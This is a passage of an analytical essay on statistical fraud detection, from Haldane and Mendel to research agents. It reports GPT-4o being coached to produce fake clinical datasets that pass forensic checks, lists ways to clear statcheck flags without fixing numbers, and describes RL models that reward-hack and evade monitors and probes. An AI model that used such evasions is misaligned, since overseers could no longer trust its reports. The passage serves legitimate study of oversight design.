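Haldane's real example is Franz Moewus, a German biologist who studied sex and heredity in single-celled algae and published *Untersuchungen über die Sexualität und Entwicklung von Chlorophyceen* (1933) from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology in Berlin. According to Haldane, Moewus's counts agreed with theory so well that if everyone on Earth had repeated the work once a month for 10¹² years, they might have expected one fit as good. (The online copy has lost the superscript and reads 1012.) About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the probability is roughly one in 3 × 10²². Haldane concludes that Moewus "certainly hadn't done any second order faking", and adds, with obvious irony, that he isn't suggesting Moewus faked anything.

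A fit this good is more incriminating than an equally improbable bad one. A bad fit can mean that the theory is wrong, some animals died or someone miscounted. Most honest mistakes add scatter to the data, and few can remove the scatter that random sampling produces even when nothing goes wrong.

Other biologists found problems in Moewus's work that were unrelated to chi-squared. Lewin (1954) reviewed the research on sex in these algae in *Sex in Microorganisms*. Moewus had reported dissolved substances that made the cells sexually active, but several researchers searched related species for such substances and found none. One examined cultures of the species Moewus had used and could not find a class of compounds to which Moewus had attributed some of the effects. Moewus had also reported that genes in his algae recombined in a way that geneticists saw in virtually no other organism. Ursula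 Philip and Haldane criticised some of his genetic results in a letter to *Nature* in 1939, and Lewin called Moewus's replies "far from satisfactory".

The case of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, is much less clear. Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, describes how the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon checked Mendel's pea counts in 1901. In one experiment, theory predicted 5,493 round seeds out of 7,324, and Mendel reported 5,474. About half of repetitions would land within 25 of the prediction, so a miss of 19 is unremarkable. But nearly all of Mendel's results for seven traits were within the corresponding limits, when only about half should have been. Franklin (2019) reports that Fisher analyzed the data more fully in 1936 and put the probability of such a good fit at 7 in 100,000.

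Fisher wrote privately that Mendel's data must be "practically all faked", but he blamed an assistant who knew what Mendel expected. Other biologists suggested that Mendel had stopped counting once a ratio looked right or had thrown out plants he thought stray pollen had contaminated. He may also have put doubtful seeds in whichever class suited the theory. Weldon suspected that Mendel had cooked his figures, but he also thought the real problem was sorting variable peas into only two categories. According to Radick, the consensus is that the data are improbably good but that this alone is not evidence of fraud.

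A χ² near zero is therefore implausible but not impossible. Selective reporting can produce it without invented numbers, as in Haldane's story of the loose cage door. Moewus's fit was far less probable than Mendel's, and other scientists confirmed Mendel's laws but could not confirm Moewus's findings.

### Did computers end the contest?

The mathematician T. W. Körner reprinted Haldane's essay in a textbook on Fourier analysis and commented that the cheaters had won the statistical war against fraud. He argued that higher-order faking used to require a great deal of calculation, and that computers had removed this labour.

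Haldane was right about what a careful faker can do against tests that use only the reported numbers. A program can invent the hedgehogs by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each animal and recording red for a number below 0.5625, green up to 0.75, blue up to 0.9375 and purple above that. The resulting counts vary exactly as honest counts would if the theory were true. So do the totals, the sums over families and the spread of the contributions, even if the faker has never heard of them. Even a sophisticated test that flags 5% of honest datasets that follow the theory will flag only 5% of the faked ones.

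But many fakers don't go to this trouble. Carlisle's baseline test worked against Fujii in 2012, even though any researcher could have simulated patients on a laptop by then. Statistical tests can still catch people who adjust the numbers by hand.

A test much like Haldane's was central to a dispute in psychology, one of the fields that Körner thought most exposed. *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* (2014) describes experiments by the social psychologist Jens Förster, whose theory predicted that one group would score low, another medium and another high. His accusers said the averages were too linear, with the medium group's average too close to the midpoint between the other two. Random variation among participants should have moved that average off the line more often.

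Statisticians disagreed about how to test this. Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, criticised one method that used only the reported means and standard deviations, but his own alternative closely agreed with the original anonymous complaint. Förster denied manipulating data, and co-authors argued that a later report for the University of Amsterdam relied on faulty statistics. The case can't establish how well such tests catch fraud, because the parties never agreed that fraud had occurred. It does illustrate the kind of regularity that simulating individual participants would have avoided.

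A simulation with the right randomness can still be wrong about the world. The hedgehog program assumes perfect 9:3:3:1 inheritance, but real organisms don't always fit that pattern. When the botanist Erich von Tschermak examined 400 hybrid pea seeds that Mendel's scheme would have counted as yellow, he recorded 40 that were not properly yellow. A specialist might notice that simulated data lacked such exceptions. A faker also has to choose how large an effect to simulate, and Crone found much larger effects in retracted psychology articles than in the controls. Haldane's mathematician anticipated this problem when he told the student to breed a few real animals first.

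Körner made an exception for the physical and biological sciences, where the possibility that someone will repeat the experiment may be enough to deter fraud. Moewus's career only partly supports this. No one managed to repeat his experiments, but by Körner's account scientists went on citing him until 1953, 14 years after Philip and Haldane's letter, and even spoke of him as a possible Nobel prize winner.

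Replication also tests the claim rather than the data, so it will not expose a student who follows the mathematician's advice and fakes evidence for a true hypothesis. With a research agent, it is also easy to mistake rerunning the code for replication. If the program that analyses the breathing exercise also generates the ratings, running it again will produce the same improvement. Only a trial with new participants could show that the exercise does nothing.

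## GPT-4o datasets before and after instruction in the checks

In November 2024 a group of mostly Italian eye researchers coached GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in the tests that a suspicious statistician would run, much as Haldane's mathematician coached a student. They counted how many forensic tests its fake data failed before and after the coaching. The experiment followed an argument about an earlier fake dataset.

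### The 2023 dataset and Wjst's objection

In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for data for a clinical trial that never took place. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, they used Advanced Data Analysis, a ChatGPT feature for statistical work. The invented patients had keratoconus, which thins the cornea and can impair vision, and each had received one of two corneal transplants. The researchers specified in advance that deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty should come out better than penetrating keratoplasty. Hanson, in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, calls this conclusion unscientific and says the data would have looked plausible to an untrained eye.

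The journal *Nature* had two researchers, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, screen the dataset for signs of fabrication. They found patients whose names did not match their recorded sex, and no link between patients' vision before and after surgery.

*Nature*'s news report also included a prediction that the technology would make it very easy to invent measurements on patients who don't exist. Matthias Wjst, a German medical researcher, thought this largely misleading. He got the dataset from the Italian group, ran a quick script on it and published the results in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial). He counted seven flaws. The dataset had no missing values, which he considers impossible in a real trial. Some patient IDs appeared twice, some names and sexes conflicted, and suspiciously many patients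 were 17. Some of the operations took place at weekends, when hospitals seldom schedule elective surgery. Visual acuity took only five different values, and the second and third digits of two variables were too uneven to be due to chance.

Other parts of the dataset looked fine to Wjst, including the complications recorded for each operation. Unlike *Nature*'s examiners, he did not expect a patient's vision before and after surgery to correlate strongly. Checking for implausible values requires knowing what is plausible in the field, and here the experts disagreed. Wjst added that an investigator would find no entry for the trial in any study registry and no backup copy of the data, and both would be missing even if the numbers were more convincing.

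Taloni accepted that the data would fail statistical scrutiny, but he told Hanson that his group had used one simple prompt and that a real forger who found a problem could fix it with further prompts. Wilkinson was less worried, because every GPT dataset he had examined so far was poor and he thought most fraud was the work of "low-skill fabricators" who wouldn't know what to ask for. His view applies to forgers who don't know the checks, unlike the one Taloni described.

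### Twelve datasets before instruction and twelve after

Wjst joined Taloni's group for the next study, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), for which they made up three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. In *Fighting AI with AI*, a post on his blog Science Surf, Wjst says the purpose was to recognise fraud like that of Surgisphere, a company whose unverifiable hospital data led journals to retract two prominent COVID-19 papers in 2020.

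The researchers first had the ordinary GPT-4o produce 12 datasets and ran 304 tests on them, about 25 for each. The tests covered demographic details, last digits, correlations, outliers, the shapes of distributions and whether values were evenly spread when they should be. The researchers also searched the records for patients whose data made no clinical sense. They found 103 signs of fabrication, a rate of 33.9%. The flaws they single out account for 62 of these.

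| Flaw in the first 12 datasets | Number found |
|---|---|
| Patients' names did not match their gender | 12 |
| Baseline visits fell on weekends | 12 |
| Study variables had almost no correlation (below 0.1) | 12 |
| Ages were miscalculated | 9 |
| Last digits showed repetitive patterns | 7 |
| A variable's distribution had a suspicious shape | 6 |
| Values lacked the expected uniformity | 4 |

The count of 12 for names and for weekend visits suggests that every dataset had both flaws. Weekend visits would be expected if the model picked dates at random, which is not how eye clinics schedule appointments. Each random date has a two in seven chance of falling on a weekend, so 20 of them would all be weekdays only about 0.1% of the time. The age errors are closer to what GRIM finds, because they involve figures that must be consistent with one another. The weak correlations probably arose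 because the model generated each variable separately, whereas in real patients different measurements of an eye are often correlated.

All of these tests need the individual patients' records. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that checks on summary statistics miss consistent fabrication. They also describe an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* analysed patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44%. The developer of a research agent can usually get the agent's data files, and so can use these more searching tests to audit it. The tests might well catch the simulated breathing-exercise ratings that pass GRIM.

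Taloni and colleagues then used their findings to build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that follows standing instructions from its creator. They designed the instructions to get datasets past authenticity checks. The custom GPT produced 12 more datasets for the same project, and when the group repeated the forensic analysis, they found 14 marks in 304 tests (4.6%). Four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic, while others still had suspiciously shaped distributions or other problems.

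The paper describes this as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but 29.3 is the difference in percentage points between 33.9% and 4.6%. The number of marks fell by 86% from the original 103. The 95% confidence interval, 23.5 to 35.1 points, matches the standard formula for two sets of 304 independent tests. But the tests were not independent, because a model that fails to account for weekends in one dataset is likely to do the same in the next. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, though hardly large enough to explain such a fall. The share of datasets that pass is much less certain, since 4 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 65%.

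Scimex's press summary, *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, made the fakes sound more convincing than they were. Probably all of the first 12 datasets failed the checks, as did two-thirds of those produced after the model had received detailed help.

### What happens to a check that the fabricator knows

Building a custom GPT doesn't retrain the underlying model, so GPT-4o could evidently already produce better fakes and needed only instructions on what "better" meant. The 33.9% rate came from a model that hadn't been told about the tests, so it gave little indication of how they would perform against one that had.

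All 24 datasets were fake, both before and after instruction. A developer who saw only the failure rate fall from 33.9% to 4.6% might have concluded that the model had become much more honest. The breathing-exercise example showed a similar pattern with assumed numbers, but these results came from a real model.

The reported failure rates are all for fakes, so it is harder to judge how close the second set came to looking real. Genuine data fail forensic tests too. If each of 25 independent tests flagged 5% of genuine datasets, only 28% of genuine datasets would pass them all, slightly less than the third of refined fakes that passed. This comparison makes the fakes look more realistic than they were, since a genuine dataset should almost never have mismatched names or clinic visits on a Sunday. Running the same tests on a few real trials would have settled the matter. Wjst himself had written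 of the 2023 dataset that a true clinical dataset would be very helpful for comparison.

For a held-out audit, it matters most whether the second set also faced tests that the instructions had not covered. The paper's abstract describes the second analysis as a repeat of the first, with the same total of 304 tests, and mentions no held-back tests. It doesn't show whether the four successful datasets would have passed an unfamiliar check. A future study could test this by instructing the model in half of the tests and scoring its datasets on the other half. If the failure rate on the undisclosed half stayed near a third, the model would have learned to pass particular tests. If that rate also fell, the instructions would have made the data more realistic in general, and holding tests back would offer less protection.

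Instructing a model also differs from penalising it. The researchers asked GPT-4o to fabricate data, and it had no real patient results to report, whereas a research agent usually has an honest option. The custom GPT also received guidance in words from people who had studied a full forensic analysis, while an agent under a training penalty has to discover by trial and error what avoids it. The agent could learn less this way, or it could find an evasion that nobody would have thought to write down. The study therefore shows that a language model from 2024 could already make better fakes, but not how often a penalty would produce them.

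Mo and colleagues argue that as checks become routine, skilled human fraudsters will also design their results to pass each one, so any system that relies on a single kind of check will become less effective over time.

### Telling a model about the data instead of the tests

General guidance seems to help a model much less than a list of its mistakes. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?* (2026) summarises a study in which GPT-4o invented cities, webpages and companies, 1,000 at a time. In real life, a few of these are enormous and most are small, a pattern that often follows a power law. A higher exponent in that law means large values are rarer. When the prompt asked only for realistic data, the exponents were between about 1.6 and 1.7, which the school considers plausible. When the prompt explicitly demanded a power law, they rose to about 3 for cities and companies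 and to between 4 and 5 for webpage visits, leaving too few very large values. The webpage data looked roughly right on a graph, but the values were bunched into steps and fitted the law poorly.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared fake measurements with real ones from a short-circuit experiment with diodes. They gave a language model either the basic circuit values or the complete procedure, including the diagram, the parts and how the instruments averaged their readings. In both cases the model wrote a script to generate the data.

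In a real circuit, separate sensors measure voltage and current, and each adds its own noise, so the measurements never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms in the real experiment and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is roughly a hundred trillion times smaller and about the size of a computer's rounding error. Haldane saw the same fault in Moewus's algae data, which fit far too well to be real measurements. The guided data, generated with the full procedure, was still unrealistic. It contained extreme values, yet all of them lay below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range in which the diodes change the circuit's behaviour.

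Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training material, but one circuit is weak evidence for such a general limit. Their guidance explained how the experiment worked, whereas the custom GPT's instructions addressed faults that examiners had already found. A model that fails when given an explanation of the experiment might do much better with instructions that address known faults.

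### Detectors and newer models

Tests on newer models have used other kinds of data, so they don't replicate the eye studies. The closest is *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026), which tests a detector for invented results tables in papers on language processing. Huang, Peng and Qu had GPT-4o write papers reporting results from experiments that nobody had run. After filtering, they had 976 of these and 1,012 recent human papers on similar topics. Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell 25 of the fake tables from 25 real ones and scored only 0.66, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

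The detector relies on the idea that a model can imitate a table's headings more easily than its numbers. A second language model, the observer, reads the headings and labels without the numbers, and then the digits alone. For each it calculates a perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. If z is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the headings, the mismatch score is

sign(z) × ln(1 + |z|)

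A high score means the digits look unusual compared with the fairly conventional headings. The detector combines this score with simpler signs. Invented tables repeat values more often, rise or fall more smoothly, use fewer decimal places, and have differences between entries that fit together less well.

Huang and colleagues trained the detector on GPT-4o papers and set its threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. It detected 93.3% of new GPT-4o papers but only 21.8% of 197 fabricated papers from GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. At the study's error rates, if 100 papers in a collection of 1,000 were GPT-5.2 fabrications, the detector would flag about 22 of them along with about 49 honest papers.

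Nobody had told GPT-5.2 about the detector or rewarded it for passing. Its tables may have been more realistic, or the detector may have learned habits peculiar to GPT-4o. In either case, a developer who kept such a detector strictly for audit could see a smaller share of tables fail from one model to the next, even if the models fabricated just as often. GRIM is safer in this respect because an impossible mean is impossible whichever model wrote it, though a newer model may write fewer impossible means.

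The detector also gives each paper the median score of its tables, so one invented table among several real ones can easily go undetected. A research agent that ran most of its experiments and made up results for the one that crashed would produce that kind of paper.

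## Statcheck in journals: a check that authors know about

Some psychology journals run statcheck on manuscripts before publishing them, and authors can run the same free program on their own drafts. Crone tested articles by people who mostly had no reason to expect such a check. Authors who submit to these journals know about the check and can respond to it, so their papers offer some evidence of whether a known check makes reports more accurate.

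### How common the errors were

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, by Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), covers 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals, of which 16,695 contained tests that statcheck could read. About half of those had an inconsistency, and about one in eight had one that could change a conclusion. Only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were wrong enough to change the conclusion, but a typical article reported 11 of them.

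Errors of this kind evidently don't disappear quickly on their own. The error rates stayed level or fell slightly between 1985 and 2013. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found almost the same rates in linguistics. Of the articles that statcheck could assess, 49% had an inconsistency and 12% had one that changed a conclusion, with no clear trend from 2000 to 2023.

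Most of the inconsistencies that statcheck finds are probably accidents. Nuijten and colleagues point out that an author gains nothing by reporting a p-value of .38 as .37. *Correction notices in psychology* quotes one notice that attributes its errors to values copied from old drafts, missed lines in the software output and outdated datasets. According to *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*, though, little is known about the main causes. The researchers had expected haste and public interest to make COVID-19 papers less accurate, but they found no difference from other preprints.

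The errors that change a conclusion look less like honest mistakes. They affected 1.56% of the p-values that authors reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Michèle Nuijten, one of statcheck's developers, said in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research* that she gets a little suspicious when a p-value of .06 is reported as less than .05. She also gave a harmless example, in which someone types a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5 and makes a very strong result look false. Authors reported about three-quarters of the p-values in the survey as significant, so honest mistakes like this will often look like exaggeration.

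### Error rates before and after journals adopted statcheck

Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two journals that made statcheck part of peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that did not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They ran statcheck on more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. These articles contained more than 147,000 test results that statcheck could read. They registered their design and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

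The main outcome was whether each p-value agreed with its test statistic and degrees of freedom. Nuijten and Wicherts also looked separately at disagreements that moved a result across the .05 line. They estimated the odds of an inconsistent p-value with multilevel logistic regression, which can allow for p-values in the same article tending to be right or wrong together. Both kinds of error fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support for the tool.

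The comparison journals help to rule out field-wide changes, such as psychologists' growing worry about findings that don't replicate, but not changes at particular journals. Journals weren't randomly assigned to use statcheck, and editors who adopt it probably care about accuracy in other ways too. *Psychological Science*, for example, had also started awarding badges to articles with public data, and authors who expect others to examine their data may check their results more carefully. The 147,000 test results don't solve this problem, because they come from only two journals that adopted statcheck and two that didn't.

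Another weakness could instead lead the study to underestimate statcheck's effect. According to Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature*, the comparison journals had never used statcheck, but authors were also running it on their own work. If some of those authors submitted to the comparison journals, error rates would have fallen there too.

### What a fall in errors can mean

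Suppose an author reports t(38) = 1.90, p = .03. The correct two-sided p-value is about .065, so statcheck flags the result. The author can clear the flag in at least four ways.

| Change | New text | When the change is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the p-value | t(38) = 1.90, p = .065 | The software gave a t-value of 1.90 |
| Change the t-value | t(38) = 2.25, p = .03 | The software gave a t-value of 2.25 |
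| Add the word "one-tailed" to the article | t(38) = 1.90, p = .03 | The author had planned a one-sided test |
| Replace the comma with a semicolon | t(38) = 1.90; p = .03 | Never, if the aim is to avoid the check |

The third change works only with an optional setting that allows for one-sided tests. The fourth works because statcheck skips results that aren't in the standard format.

The help page on the statcheck website tells authors to return to their statistical software to find which number is wrong. An author who does this will usually end up with a correct result. But Nuijten and Wicherts measured only whether the printed numbers agreed, so their study can't distinguish a corrected typing error from a number that someone altered to fit. It also can't show whether authors analyzed their data more carefully. An author who rechecks the analysis may catch mistakes that statcheck can't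 detect because the printed numbers are still consistent, such as including the wrong participants.

The steeper fall in errors around .05 shows that authors and journals did more than correct trivial decimal errors. To learn how they resolved the errors around .05, someone would have to compare submitted manuscripts with the published versions and the raw data.

These corrections can matter a great deal to an author. Etemady and Roettger read the text around 164 errors that changed whether a result was significant, and in 155 cases could tell how the authors had interpreted the result. In 132 of these (85%), the interpretation matched the reported p-value. In the other 23 it matched the recomputed value, so the reported p-value was probably a typing error. If the p-value is wrong in one of the 132 cases, an honest correction means withdrawing or weakening a claim, while changing the t-value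 lets the claim stand. In some of the 132, though, the t-value will be the typing error and the claim will have been right.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, offers another explanation for the fall. Böschen, who wrote a rival program for extracting statistics, tried statcheck on 187 made-up results and found many ordinary ways of writing a test that it didn't recognise. He argues that many results in the journal study may have passed only because statcheck didn't detect them. According to an estimate on statcheck's own website, the program finds about 60% of the tests in typical psychology journals.

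This objection weakens the comparison less than it first seems to. If statcheck misses the same share of results in every journal and period, it should still detect a steeper fall in errors among the results it can read. The missed results could explain the fall only if errors at the statcheck journals had moved into formats that the program can't read. A large shift of that kind should reduce the number of readable results per article.

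An author can also clear some flags without making any number more accurate. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck's results with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Of the 56 p-values that statcheck marked as inconsistent, 11 were reported as "p = .000", which is impossible because a p-value is never exactly zero. Writing "p < .001" instead clears the flag. For another 11, authors had corrected the p-values for multiple tests, as good practice often requires. Dropping the correction would clear these flags too, but it would make the article worse.

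Nuijten and colleagues consider such corrections too rare to distort their totals, since only 96 of the 30,717 articles mentioned "Bonferroni", the best-known method. But there are many other methods, and 11 cases in 49 articles suggest that searching for one or two names misses many corrections.

### Should the check be public?

Anyone can upload a paper to the statcheck website and see the result within about a second, so someone who has made up a t-value and a p-value can keep adjusting them until they are consistent. Mo and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation from skilled fraudsters.

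Nuijten wants as many people as possible to use statcheck. In the interview, she said it can improve everybody's work and encouraged authors to run it before they submit, so they can avoid a published correction later. She admitted keeping fairly tight control of its development, but only because she feared that other programmers might introduce mistakes. The publisher PsychOpen, which uses statcheck for quality checks, also presents it as a benefit to authors. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, which used statcheck, suggests that knowing about the check may be enough to encourage more careful reporting.

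Journals would gain little by hiding their use of statcheck, since Crone's results suggest that it exposes few frauds anyway. When authors know about the check, honest ones can find and correct their mistakes.

Publicizing a check that depends on a forger's ignorance, such as a search for clinic visits on Sundays, has a different balance of benefits and risks. Publishing a list of such flaws shows a forger what to avoid, as Taloni's group did for GPT-4o in its instructions. Honest researchers gain much less from the list, since real clinic records rarely have these flaws.

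### From authors to agents

The journal study is encouraging for developers who want to use a check during training, but only if most of the errors are honest mistakes. Suppose statcheck flags 100 results. Everyone who made a mistake looks up the right number, and everyone who invented a number alters it until it passes. If 95 were mistakes, 95 results get corrected and five false ones pass the check. If only 20 were mistakes, 80 false results pass.

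Psychology is probably closer to the first case, but a research agent could be closer to either. Much human error comes from retyping software output, which an agent can avoid by having its code write the results table. But an agent that writes its report as ordinary text can still miscopy a number, and an agent under pressure to finish may invent one. The developer would need to know how common each problem was before adding the penalty.

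Authors also have stronger reasons than an agent in training to correct an error honestly. They can look up the right t-value in a few minutes, whereas inventing one risks retraction and perhaps their career, especially if the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. An agent that invents a value risks only a lower reward, and only if the judge notices.

An author might submit a few papers a year, while an agent making eight attempts at each of Faraday's 242 training tasks would write 1,936 reports in a single pass. An author who gets away with altering a t-value affects only that paper. But if a dishonest correction scores well in some of the agent's reports, training makes it more likely in later ones, even if the agent first produced it by accident.

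A flag also has different consequences. The statcheck website gives an author a list of suspect results and advice on how to correct them, whereas a training penalty gives the agent only a lower score. It would be closer to the journals' practice to let the agent run statcheck on its own draft and look up each flagged result in its saved output, with no effect on the reward. The study by Nuijten and Wicherts supports this use more directly than it supports a penalty.

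A penalty could also train agents to adapt to statcheck's quirks. With a deduction of 0.1 for each failed check, a report with six inconsistent p-values loses 0.6. The same report with semicolons in place of the commas loses nothing, because statcheck no longer reads the results. But an agent that properly corrects its p-values for multiple tests could lose reward for each one. An automatic penalty gives the agent no chance to explain the correction, as a human author could to an editor.

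## Detectors used as penalties in reinforcement learning

A short search of preprints found no experiment that put GRIM, statcheck or a similar check into an agent's reward and measured the effect on its behaviour, though the search could have missed one. The nearest thing is advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends that developers of research agents use the agent's tool output to confirm that every cited source exists, and penalise claims they can't verify. The guide gives expected quality scores, based on similar work rather than measurements, of 4.1 out of 5 for reports from an agent trained with GRPO and 3.4 for reports from an agent that had only imitated examples.

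*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines real fabrication, namely legal and medical references that language models make up. Its design can show whether invented references become more or less common from one training stage to the next, but not which reward caused the change, a limitation stated in the paper.

Better evidence comes from experiments with other detectors. A detector here means any automatic test for bad behaviour, such as a fixed formula, a language-model judge, or a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations). In these experiments, a model can earn reward by cheating on a task, but loses some reward when the detector flags its answer. The cheating corresponds to a research agent's fabrication, and the deduction to a penalty for failing GRIM.

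### Honesty or hidden cheating

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) raised the main concern about such penalties in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their detector read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, and training penalised working that looked suspicious. According to the summary of this result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), the penalty can remove visible signs of cheating faster than it removes the cheating. This is evasion, a change that makes a detector less likely to flag a model while the bad behaviour continues.

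A penalty can also make a model honest. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against deception probes under many combinations of settings and mapped the outcomes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. According to Zhou and Tao, the result depended on the quality of the detector, the size of the penalty for flagged answers, and the size of the KL penalty, a common deduction from the reward that grows as a model's outputs move away from those of the model it started as. With a very small KL penalty, models often cheated and evaded the detector. Models became honest when both penalties were high enough.

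A likely reason is that fooling a detector often takes unusual behaviour, which a high KL penalty discourages. If so, the penalty preserves honesty only in a model that was fairly honest to begin with. Yang and colleagues found that agents faced with missing data fabricated some in more than half of runs, and a high KL penalty would tend to preserve that behaviour too.

### Accurate detectors that failed

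Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, asked what makes a detector keep working during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A loophole let it substitute its own tests, so a wrong program could earn all 3.5 points. Without a detector, all ten runs ended with more cheating answers than correct ones.

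Two detectors then checked for cheating, and each flag subtracted 3 points from the model's reward. One was a probe built from examples of deception in unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B. It was given a general description of cheating that didn't mention the loophole. On a fixed set of answers, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. The model still ended up cheating in most runs. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues measured it, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training.

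The experiments also included simulated detectors, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These detectors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, and their mistakes followed no pattern that a model could learn. At 90% and 70% accuracy, the simulated detectors matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both in suppressing cheating and in how well the model could code afterwards.

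The 90% detector worked because it made the average reward for honesty higher than the average reward for cheating. Cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, which gives 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55, and false alarms reduced this to about 1.25. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty, so that detector shouldn't have deterred cheating.

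The judge's 86% accuracy came largely from recognising honest answers. It caught 67% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other answers. At those rates, the average reward was 1.48 for cheating and 1.45 for honesty, nearly equal even before the model had adapted. Part of the judge's failure was therefore ordinary weakness as a detector. But the judge did no better than the 70% detector, which caught about as many cheats and raised far more false alarms. That comparison is the stronger evidence that patterned errors did damage.

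Accuracy before training also did not distinguish good judges from bad ones. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 were both right about 85% of the time on the fixed answers. The trained model solved 12.7% of test problems after training against Qwen3 235B, barely more than before training, and 19.4% after training against GLM 5.1. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

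The model trained against the probe first exploited the probe's existing mistakes. Later its activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. Wong and colleagues say this contradicts the Obfuscation Atlas, because an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause the shift. A probe built from cheating answers in three earlier runs of the same task worked better. It prevented all cheating when they repeated those runs. It also kept cheating down in seven runs with new seeds, but the activations shifted again in those seven.

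### Light penalties, heavy penalties and dropped answers

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, whether it was fixed or rose with the detector's score, and how readily the detector flagged an answer. They summarised these settings as a ratio, the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Runs with a higher ratio ended in cheating less often (a correlation of −0.65). They also tended to show larger shifts in activations away from the probe, but this correlation was weaker (−0.24).

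Light or infrequent penalties had no effect on cheating. The model didn't need to evade them, because cheating still earned enough reward after the penalty. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct program and rose with the probe's score, the model stopped trying to solve the problems in 40% of runs and produced worthless answers that the detector didn't flag. Such collapses were rare in other settings, with 12 in 670 runs overall. The KL penalty stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher one would have made heavy detector penalties safer, as the Obfuscation Atlas would suggest.

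False alarms can teach a model to avoid a detector even if the model never cheats. In one run, the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, and every flag was wrong because the model never cheated. Over 400 steps, the activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. To a developer who watched only the flags, this would have looked like a large improvement in honesty.

A developer can drop a flagged answer instead of penalising it, so that the answer has no influence on the next update. No penalty then pushes the model away from whatever the detector flags. With probes, dropping flagged answers completely prevented the shift in activations. It didn't prevent cheating, because the cheats that the probe missed stayed in training and kept their full reward. With judges, dropping flagged answers had no advantage over penalising them.

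Dropping flagged answers from training can fail even when the labels are perfect. Wong and colleagues removed every answer that met their definition of a cheat, but cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition covered only wrong programs that passed by replacing the tests. Some answers replaced the tests but also contained a correct program, and others tried to cheat and failed. Both kinds stayed in training, and nothing discouraged the behavior they shared with the successful cheats.

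A developer who dropped reports that fail GRIM would face the same problem. With samples of 20, about one in five carelessly invented means passes by chance. Those reports would stay in training and keep their reward, so the agent could still learn to invent means.

Dropping flagged answers from training does make false alarms less harmful. In the second task, a medical chat, the model could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The most successful probe flagged 75% of such answers in an offline test, along with 48% of acceptable ones. Used as a penalty, it would have punished nearly half of all good answers. Dropping the flagged answers instead meant losing training data, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and agreement with wrong guesses fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

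Cheating also became less common when Wong and colleagues replaced many of the hard programming problems with easier ones. It took over in 60% of runs without a detector, down from 100%, and started about 70 steps later on average. Honest attempts succeed more often on easier problems, so cheating adds less reward. Raising the reward for an honest null result would similarly reduce the advantage of cheating.

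### Invented facts in biographies

The third task is the closest to fabrication in research reports. The model had to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. One language model listed the factual claims in the paragraph, and another compared each with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. The reward combined three scores between 0 and 1, with a deduction for overly simple prose:

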